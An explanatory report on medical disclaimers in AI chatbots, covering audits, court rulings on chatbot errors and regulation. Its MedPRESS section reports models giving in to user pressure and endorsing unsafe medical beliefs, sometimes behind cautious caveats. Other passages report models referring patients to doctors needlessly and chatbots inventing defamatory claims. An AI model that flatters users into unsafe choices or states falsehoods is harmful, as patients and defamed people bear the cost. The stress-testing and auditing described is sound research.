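The example assumes that the law-test rates apply to a chatbot that is usually right, though they come from people who disagreed with an AI that was wrong half the time. The fall from 56% to 44% was only borderline significant. The example also assumes that the disclaimer doesn't change how often people follow right answers, and that the filter doesn't make them trust the remaining answers more.

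It also counts only the errors people take from the AI, not the ones they make themselves. On the law questions, 36% of first answers were right, so many people will still get a question wrong when the filter withholds the AI's answer. The filter also adds errors if the message that an answer is missing misleads people, as it seems to have misled the clinicians. The 50%-and-5% filter withholds 95 answers, so 16 extra mistakes, about one for every six answers withheld, would erase its advantage over the disclaimer.

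## Disclaimers in products on the market

Several teams have measured how often AI models include disclaimers in medical answers by sending the same questions to many models and counting the warnings in the replies. Their results range from about 1% to 97% of answers, mostly because some teams counted only statements that the AI is not a doctor, while others also counted advice to see one.

### The fall from 26% to 1%

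*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found disclaimers in 26.3% of answers from a model released in 2022, but only 0.97% of those from models released in 2025. The study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2025 (Morton, *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*).

The researchers collected 500 questions that patients commonly type into search engines, 100 in each of five areas: symptoms, emergencies, medication, mental health and test results. They asked models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek each question three times. An answer counted as having a disclaimer only if it explicitly said something like "I am not qualified to give medical advice". "Consult your physician" did not count.

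Sharma and colleagues ran the tests between February and April 2025, so the years refer to the models' release dates, not to what users saw at the time. They also queried the models through the API for software developers, which leaves out any notice on a chatbot's own page. Someone using ChatGPT in 2025 could still see "ChatGPT can make mistakes" under an answer that the researchers counted as having no disclaimer.

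The yearly averages depend heavily on a few models. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from 2022. The 2024 average was 7.5%, but Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 57.2%. If the nine listed 2024 models counted equally, it accounted for more than six of the 7.5 percentage points. But the rate also fell between models from the same developer, so the mix of models can't explain the whole decline.

| Developer | Earlier model | Answers with a disclaimer | 2025 model | Answers with a disclaimer |
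|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2022) | 26.3% | GPT-4.5 | 0% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) | 57.2% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 7.3% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.8% |
| xAI | Grok Beta (2023) | 6% | Grok 3 | 0% |

The study's figures for medical images are less reliable. The July 2025 preprint reports that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. But it also reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers with 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin photographs. Even with almost none from the other three 2025 models, a simple average for that year's models comes to about 10%.

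Outsiders can't tell why the disclaimers disappeared, because developers don't publish how they shape such behaviour. On images, more accurate models tended to include fewer disclaimers (r = −0.64), but newer models differ from older ones in many other ways. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* (2025), Pat Pataranutaporn suggests that companies have a commercial motive, since people worry less about false advice and use the product more when there is no warning. That is plausible, but it is an outside researcher's guess.

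### "I am not a doctor" and "see a doctor"

The measured rate of disclaimers depends heavily on what counts as one. In an earlier test of ChatGPT-3.5, *Assessing ChatGPT as a Medical Consultation Assistant for Chronic Hepatitis B* (2024) found that 61.4% of answers included advice to see a doctor or other health care provider. Only 10.8% of answers to questions about clinical practice included a statement that the model was not a doctor, or could not diagnose or treat.

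In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 227 messages that patients had sent to online doctors, and rated the disclaimers and referrals in the answers on a single scale. The scale started at no disclaimer and rose to a general disclaimer, then advice to see a doctor if symptoms continue or get worse, then plain advice to seek care, and finally urgent advice to do so. Each answer received the highest level it reached, so one that said both "I am not a doctor" and "make an appointment" counted only as a referral.

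On this scale, 97% of the 908 answers included advice to see a professional, at least under some conditions, and the advice was stronger when the patient's problem was more urgent. All but four of the 160 answers to high-urgency messages contained plain or urgent advice to get care. Grok 3, which never gave a disclaimer by Sharma's definition, gave plain or urgent referrals in 89% of its answers here.

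The models were worse at telling patients when they did not need a doctor. A physician and a psychologist had judged that online advice was enough, at least initially, for 77 of the messages. Judging from the published counts, at least 57% of the answers to those messages still contained a plain or urgent referral. GPT-4o also gave urgent advice in at most 21 of its 40 answers to high-urgency messages, though some of those patients may have needed timely rather than immediate care. A referral that appears in nearly every answer works much like a general warning, and is useful to patients only to the extent that its strength varies with the danger.

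Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, counted disclaimers and referrals separately. They collected 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about 19 mental-health cases, and used another language model to classify the answers. They found that 85% of the answers recommended seeing a professional, while 11% disclaimed medical competence.

| Audit | What counted | Share of answers |
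|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, 2025 models | A statement that the AI is not a medical professional | 1% |
| Hepatitis B study, clinical questions | "I am not a doctor" or "I cannot give diagnosis or treatment" | 10.8% |
| Hepatitis B study, all questions | Advice to see a doctor or other health care provider | 61.4% |
| Reis and colleagues | Advice to see a professional, even if only when symptoms get worse | 97% |
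| Flathers and colleagues | A statement that the AI is not a doctor or not qualified | 11% |
| Flathers and colleagues | Advice to see a professional | 85% |

Even advice to see a professional is hard to count consistently. Flathers and colleagues had human coders check 200 of the answers. The coders found such advice in 74% of them, and the language model found it in 85%. The coders agreed with each other about this advice on only 77% of answers, compared with 93% for whether an answer said that the AI was not a doctor.

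Models also varied widely around the 11% average. Twenty-one of the 41 disclaimed competence in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%. Flathers and colleagues found no clear pattern across developers or model generations, so the downward trend Sharma found doesn't clearly continue into 2026. Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in Sharma's test, even on mental health, but Grok 4.3 included one in more than half of its answers to patients and caregivers.

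Companies can describe either a statement that the model is not a doctor or a referral to a professional as a safeguard. In an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic said that Claude is trained to acknowledge its limits as an AI when people ask medical questions. In the mental-health audit, each of the nine Claude models said it was not a doctor in at most 5% of its answers to any group of users, but the models did refer most patients and caregivers to a professional.

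### How the question changes the count

How often a model includes disclaimers can vary widely by topic. In Sharma's test, GPT-3.5 Turbo included them in 80.7% of answers about mental health and 0.3% of answers about medication. Someone who audited the model mostly with medication questions would have concluded that it hardly ever included disclaimers.

Disclaimer rates can also differ between studies of the same topic. Flathers and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 Turbo about mental health, but found disclaimers in only 12% of its answers to patients and 24% of its answers to caregivers. Their questions described a person's symptoms and asked for a recommendation, whereas Sharma's were typical web searches. One team detected disclaimers by searching for set phrases and checking by hand, while the other used a language model.

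How often models recommend a professional also depends on who appears to be asking. Flathers and colleagues wrote each case in three versions: a clinician's notes on a patient, a caregiver's account of a loved one, and a patient's own informal message. Models recommended a professional in 95% of answers to caregivers and patients, compared with 66% of answers to clinicians. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 86% of answers to patients and 18% of answers to clinicians. Clinicians need the advice less, so a lower rate is reasonable. But anyone can write like a clinician, and the test can't separate the effect of the stated role from the effect of the clinical wording.

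Models that include disclaimers in text answers can omit them when answering questions about images. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of advice on low back pain, Claude 4.5 Sonnet included a disclaimer in all 25 of its text answers and none of its five answers about images. Across all the models tested, the disclaimer rate was 82.8% for text answers and 28% for answers about images.

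*Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays. Sharma and colleagues had found them in 11.7% of answers about mammograms from the May 2024 version of the same model, and in none from the November version. Both teams looked for explicit statements about the AI's limits, so differences in definition can't explain most of the gap. The prompts, the type of image and the model version could all have contributed.

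Each rate from these audits therefore applies only to the questions asked and the model versions tested, not to ChatGPT or Claude in general.

### Where Google put its warning

Counting disclaimers in the text also doesn't measure whether people see them. Gregory reported in the Guardian in February 2026 that Google showed no disclaimer when people first received medical advice in an AI Overview, the AI-written summary above its search results. The disclaimer appeared only if they clicked "Show more", below all the additional advice and in a smaller, lighter font. It told them to consult a professional for medical advice or a diagnosis and warned that "AI responses may include mistakes".

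Someone who read only the first summary would not see that text. Sonali Sharma, who worked on the disclaimer audit, told the newspaper that a complete-looking summary may discourage people from reading further.

Google did not deny that the warning was missing from the first view or that its font was smaller. A spokesperson said that AI Overviews do encourage people to seek medical advice, and that the summaries frequently mention it "when appropriate". An earlier study, *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), examined 1,508 real searches about baby care and pregnancy and found medical safeguards in just 11% of AI Overviews. That gives some reason to doubt "frequently", but many such searches may not call for a doctor, so the audit doesn't directly contradict Google.

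No one appears to have reported a change in the warning's position since. In January, Google had already removed AI Overviews for some searches about liver tests. Gizmodo explained that someone with liver disease might delay follow-up care after reading an AI-generated account of what counts as normal. Google said its clinicians had found that much of the criticised information was not inaccurate. Removing a summary protects even people who never read warnings, but only on the searches Google selects, and it also removes any correct information the summary contained.

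### Cautious wording in unsafe answers

The audits of disclaimers mostly didn't check whether the advice was safe. Suppose someone with sudden weakness in one arm asks a chatbot whether it can wait, and the chatbot replies that they can rest until morning but should see a doctor if it gets worse. This answer would count as a referral on the scale used by Reis and colleagues, although sudden weakness can be a sign of a stroke, for which any delay is dangerous.

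Joy and Farhan (2026) tested for this kind of failure in *MedPRESS*. They wrote 600 conversations in which a user holds an unsafe medical belief and presses the model to agree. The user first asks about the belief, then cites personal experience, then friends and family, then articles or videos, and finally demands agreement. Twenty models each went through every conversation under four sets of instructions.

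A language model compared each reply with physician-reviewed safe advice for that case. A reply that supported the unsafe belief counted as unsafe agreement even if it included warnings. Models agreed with the belief in 5.9% of replies to the first question, but in 58.5% once the user mentioned personal experience and 75.7% after the final demand.

Joy and Farhan found that many of the unsafe answers sounded cautious. These answers mentioned risks or recommended professional care, then gave the user conditional permission, instructions for monitoring symptoms, or reasoning about doses. An audit therefore can't treat a warning as proof that an answer is safe. The published rate of unsafe agreement combines answers with and without such caveats, so it doesn't show how often unsafe answers include them.

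When users cited friends and family, unsafe agreement fell to 39.0%, but 46.3% of replies were ambiguous. These replies often mentioned a risk without clearly telling the user that the belief was unsafe, and a user who wants permission could easily take that as a yes.

Telling the models not to give in to pressure reduced unsafe agreement from 58.0% to 43.9% across the five turns. In one conversation about taking two products that both contain acetaminophen (paracetamol), GPT-OSS-120B, given such an instruction, gave safe advice for three turns but agreed with the user after the user mentioned outside evidence.

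These rates probably overstate the problem for the best chatbots. Most of the models tested were open-weight, many of them small, and Joy and Farhan could not afford to include more of the leading commercial models. GPT-5.4-Mini did best, with unsafe agreement in 21.9% of its replies, but half of its conversations still contained at least one unsafe reply. The users' messages also followed a script, whereas a real patient might accept good advice the first time.

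### Fewer disclaimers and harm to users

A fall in disclaimers doesn't show whether more people came to harm, because the models changed at the same time. Suppose an older model gives 100 wrong answers in 1,000, all with disclaimers, and a newer one gives 50, all without. Bo and colleagues found that on law questions, people followed 44% of bad advice with a disclaimer and 56% without one. At those rates, people would follow 44 wrong answers from the older model and 28 from the newer one.

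With the disclaimer, people would have followed only 22 of the newer model's wrong answers, so removing it led to six extra errors. A simple comparison over time would miss these and suggest that the removal had done no damage, or had even helped. Detecting them requires a comparison group that uses the same model at the same time and still sees the warning.

None of these audits had such a group, or any users at all. Researchers sent the questions and counted words in the replies, so the audits can't show whether anyone noticed a warning, checked an answer or went to a doctor. Reis and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a health care professional, but we can't infer from that result what happened when companies removed disclaimers from their own products.

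A chatbot's developer could test whether a disclaimer makes users more likely to check answers. It could show the notice to a random half of its users and record how often each half opened a source or asked the chatbot to justify its answer. Joy and Farhan cite an analysis of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, which shows that large sets of usage data can reach the public. That analysis described what people asked about but not whether they verified the replies.

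Click data would still miss anyone who phoned a pharmacist, and it wouldn't show whether a patient recovered. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI guidance causes harm, no record exists outside the platform, users have no channel for reporting it, and independent researchers can't measure the consequences. Menczer recommends measures to make such harm observable, ranging from voluntary steps by the platforms to regulation.

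## What courts and regulators accept as protection

Some harm from wrong AI answers becomes visible outside the platform because the people affected go to court. Judges decide who is responsible for the harm, so a disclaimer can protect the company that wrote it even if researchers find that it doesn't change what users do.

According to TechSpot, the terms of use for Microsoft's Copilot assistant described it as being for entertainment purposes only and added "Use Copilot at your own risk", while Microsoft was building it into Windows and its productivity software. Someone who asks Copilot to fix a spreadsheet isn't reading the terms, so the terms can hardly affect what that person does with the answer. But they might help Microsoft in a lawsuit, since an American judge counted a similar passage in OpenAI's terms in OpenAI's favour.

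### An airline passenger and a radio host

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims case about a chatbot's wrong answer, in 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that people who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the reply linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt believed the chatbot and bought two tickets at full price, and the airline later refused a partial refund.

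To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this reliance caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also found that the airline hadn't explained why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

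The decision mentions no warning on the chatbot, so it doesn't settle whether one would have helped Air Canada. A warning could have made Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot look less reasonable. But the chatbot's reply linked to the correct policy, which is more useful to a customer than a general warning, and the tribunal still held the airline liable. Air Canada also cited its contract terms but didn't produce them, so the tribunal never decided whether they could have shifted responsibility.

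*Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in Georgia in May 2025, was a defamation case about a statement the user did not believe. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT did this accurately when he pasted in passages from the complaint. When he gave it a link instead, it replied that it couldn't open the document. After he tried repeatedly, it falsely stated that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the group's money. Riehl worked out within about 90 minutes that this was false.

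The court ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds, as the law firm Loeb & Loeb explains in *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact. Second, Walters had not shown negligence, or the higher level of fault that public figures must prove. Third, Walters admitted that he had suffered no damage. Warnings supported the first two grounds. On negligence, the court also relied on unrebutted expert testimony about OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors.

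| | *Moffatt* | *Walters* |
|---|---|---|
| Who sued | The user | The person the answer was about |
| Central question about the user | Was it reasonable to rely on the answer? | Would a reasonable reader take the answer as fact? |
| What the user did | Believed it and bought tickets | Researched it and rejected it |
| Subject of the answer | The company's own fare policy | A lawsuit between other parties |
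| Warnings | None mentioned in the decision | Several, including one about the document in question |
| Loss | C$650.88 | None |

The two results are therefore compatible. An airline can be expected to know its own refund rules, and a grieving customer had no reason to doubt what it said about them. Riehl had a copy of the complaint, had seen ChatGPT invent things before, and had received a message saying the chatbot couldn't read the link.

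That message was closer to an answer-specific cue than to a general warning, since it concerned the document Riehl wanted summarised. It's hard to say how the court would have ruled if the only warning had been a line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". The warnings did not decide the outcome alone, because Walters would have lost anyway for lack of damages.

In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman says the case was too weak to offer more than limited lessons. He also points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat defamation claims, this type of lawsuit cannot succeed. *Defamation in the AI Era*, a briefing by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes the grounds for the ruling as narrow. It contrasts the case with a pending one in Minnesota, where a solar company alleges that customers cancelled contracts after a Google AI Overview falsely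 reported that the state's attorney general had sued it. Those customers were members of the public, and the AI Overview cited sources that made it look reliable.

The Georgia court also said that a reasonable user like Riehl would not have believed the output without trying to verify it. Many real users are less careful, like the people in Yazan and colleagues' experiment who never checked an answer on an ordinary web page. This doesn't make the ruling wrong, because the law uses the reasonable reader as a standard rather than a prediction of what people will do. But a warning can then defeat a claim even when many readers would have believed the falsehood. The person defamed bears the harm, and may never have seen the warning or been able to act on it.

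### Rulings from 2026

In May 2026 a regional court in Munich gave much less weight to the idea that people know AI makes mistakes (LG München I, 2026). It issued an interim injunction against Google for two related publishing companies. When someone searched for their online shop's name with the German word for "scam", a search that Google's autocomplete suggested, Google showed an AI Overview describing the shop as known for dubious business practices. The overview linked the publishers to unrelated companies, a connection that none of its cited web pages made.

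Google argued that users could check the links and knew they had to, because nobody should trust AI-generated information blindly. The court answered that liability for a statement doesn't normally go away because readers could disprove it. It compared people who read only the overview with people who read only a newspaper's front page. The overview was a complete statement with no sign that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check. The court added that if users had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

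A visible disclaimer would have answered only part of this reasoning. It would have supplied the missing hint of unreliability, but the court's main point was that Google had made a false statement of its own, whether or not readers could check it. The publishers also had an easier task than Walters, because German law did not require them to prove fault to make Google stop repeating the claims. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) notes that the theory of liability was unusual, though the falsehood was ordinary.

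Google's handling of the complaint also counted against it. The publishers' lawyers wrote on 2 February and then used Google's online form, but a similar overview still appeared on 10 February. The court found that Google could have compared the text with its sources but had not. Google later showed different summaries, one of which corrected the specific error, as a general notice cannot, by including a warning not to confuse the shop with a dubious company.

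Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that Google has announced an appeal, so the decision may not last. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, reports that a Berlin court took a different view of AI search summaries four days after the Munich ruling. The Berlin court reasoned that users understand them as summaries of other people's websites, and it declined to treat them as the search company's own commercial statements. The Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition rather than reputation, so the rulings don't directly conflict. But the courts disagree about how people read an AI summary, which researchers could test by asking users whose claims they think they are reading.

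Google is also defending a case in Delaware, where the activist Robby Starbuck alleges that its chatbots generated false sexual-assault accusations and criminal records. Google sought dismissal, arguing among other things that the tools carried explicit warnings about inaccuracies, according to Quinn Emanuel. On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams let the case go ahead, saying that its first stage depended on ordinary defamation precedents (Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*). The warnings did not end the case early, but they could still help Google later.

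Starbuck says he told Google about the false statements several times over two years. Quinn Emanuel notes that courts traditionally judge fault at the time of publication, so a later complaint may come too late to matter. That reasoning suits a newspaper article better than a chatbot, which can generate the same falsehood again after the company has heard about it. A notice that errors are possible is also a weak defense for a company that knows about a particular error.

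Across these cases, responsibility has tended to fall on whoever could most easily have checked the AI's output. Air Canada could have compared its chatbot's answers with its own policy, Google could have compared the overview with the linked pages, and Riehl had the complaint to check against. This pattern comes from only a few decisions in different legal systems, and no court has stated it as a rule.

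### Lawyers who file invented citations

Lawyers can look up a case before citing it, and courts have punished those who did not. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York imposed sanctions over invented citations. In *Zhang v. Chen* (2024), a child custody dispute, a British Columbia court ordered a lawyer to pay costs and audit all their files after citations generated by ChatGPT turned out to be fake. In *Ko v. Li* (2025), an Ontario judge ordered a lawyer to explain why they should not be held in contempt. Blanchard and colleagues observe that judges treat these cases as lawyers failing to verify their work, not as excusable errors by a tool.

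The user's role affects how much checking courts and tribunals expect. The tribunal in Moffatt did not expect an airline customer to double-check an answer about fares, but courts expect lawyers to verify what they file, whatever produced it. That professional duty applies with or without a disclaimer.

Sanctions make it clear who is responsible, but invented material keeps reaching courts. Blanchard and colleagues report that Damien Charlotin's public database of such cases listed 1,434 worldwide on 14 May 2026. They suggest that warnings and policies may not be enough when checking is optional or burdensome.

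The count can't show how well warnings or sanctions work. It includes only cases that someone detected, and it doesn't record how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many errors they caught before filing. If warnings cut the share of AI-assisted filings with invented citations by a third while the number of AI-assisted filings tripled, the number of cases would still double. Better detection would also raise the count, even if lawyers had become more careful.

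### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act contains both kinds of response to overconfidence. Article 9 puts design ahead of information for high-risk systems, as safety engineers do for machinery. Article 14 uses human oversight to address automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over evidence against it. Article 50 covers disclosure, which Blanchard and colleagues summarise as requiring that users be informed and that AI-generated content be identifiable.

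Article 50 can achieve its aim without reducing over-reliance, because people can know that an answer came from AI without knowing that it is wrong. For instance, the plain AI label that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested did not make their chatbot measurably less persuasive. Disclosure is more useful where people might not realise that AI was involved, as with a realistic image or an article without a byline.

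Oversight is a more direct response to automation bias, but it works only if the overseer can find the AI's errors. That requires time and an independent source to check against, as well as qualifications. Even physicians with AI training did worse when ChatGPT's suggestions contained errors.

The design-first rule in Article 9 comes closest to preventing errors, but only where developers can build a workable constraint. It doesn't cover systems that aren't classed as high-risk, even though users may rely on them for serious decisions.

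LG München I held that the Act gave the Munich publishers only the right to complain to a market surveillance authority, in addition to any remedies they already had under national law. The Act's provisions take effect in stages, and the court did not need to decide which were already in force. Its reasoning implies that a company can follow the Act's disclosure rules and still be liable for what its system states.

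Grünecker argues that a code of practice on transparency for AI-generated content supports the Berlin court's more lenient view, because the code doesn't treat everything a model generates as authored by its provider. But the code isn't binding, and since it deals with transparency, it probably wasn't written to settle who is liable for a false accusation.

Regulators can also look at what a company promises outside its disclaimers. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission began a campaign against deceptive claims about AI. One of its targets, DoNotPay, had to pay $193,000 for marketing a chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the same organisation often writes both the disclaimer and the advertising, and that the advertising can undo the doubt the disclaimer is meant to create. Action against false marketing may therefore help users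 in a way that another disclaimer would not.

### Laws that require reminders

In 2025, California (SB 243) and New York passed laws that require companion chatbots to remind people that they are not talking to a human. Oregon followed in March 2026. Washington's HB 2225, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is more prescriptive than some of the earlier laws, according to Subramanian. It requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that, or every hour for minors.

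These reminders are meant to stop people from mistaking a chatbot for a person. They don't address whether its answers are right, so they can't be expected to reduce overconfidence. They could help users who are confused about what the chatbot is, but many already know it's a machine. Subramanian argues that an hourly reminder is unlikely to solve emotional over-reliance, and people may soon stop noticing it. Some researchers also worry that the reminders could distress isolated people.

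Washington's law requires more than reminders. For minors, companies must prevent sexually explicit content and manipulative techniques, such as urging a child to come back for companionship or to keep secrets from trusted adults. They must also have procedures for detecting suicidal thoughts, referring users to crisis services and keeping the chatbot from encouraging self-harm. These built-in constraints protect users who ignore the reminders, if the detection works.

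The public may not be able to tell whether it does. Companies must publish their self-harm procedures and the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous year, but not how often their safeguards failed. A company that reports 10,000 referrals might have a sensitive detector, many users in distress, or a system that sends crisis messages to people who don't need them. Subramanian wants companies to publish failure rates too and give independent evaluators access to more detailed evidence.
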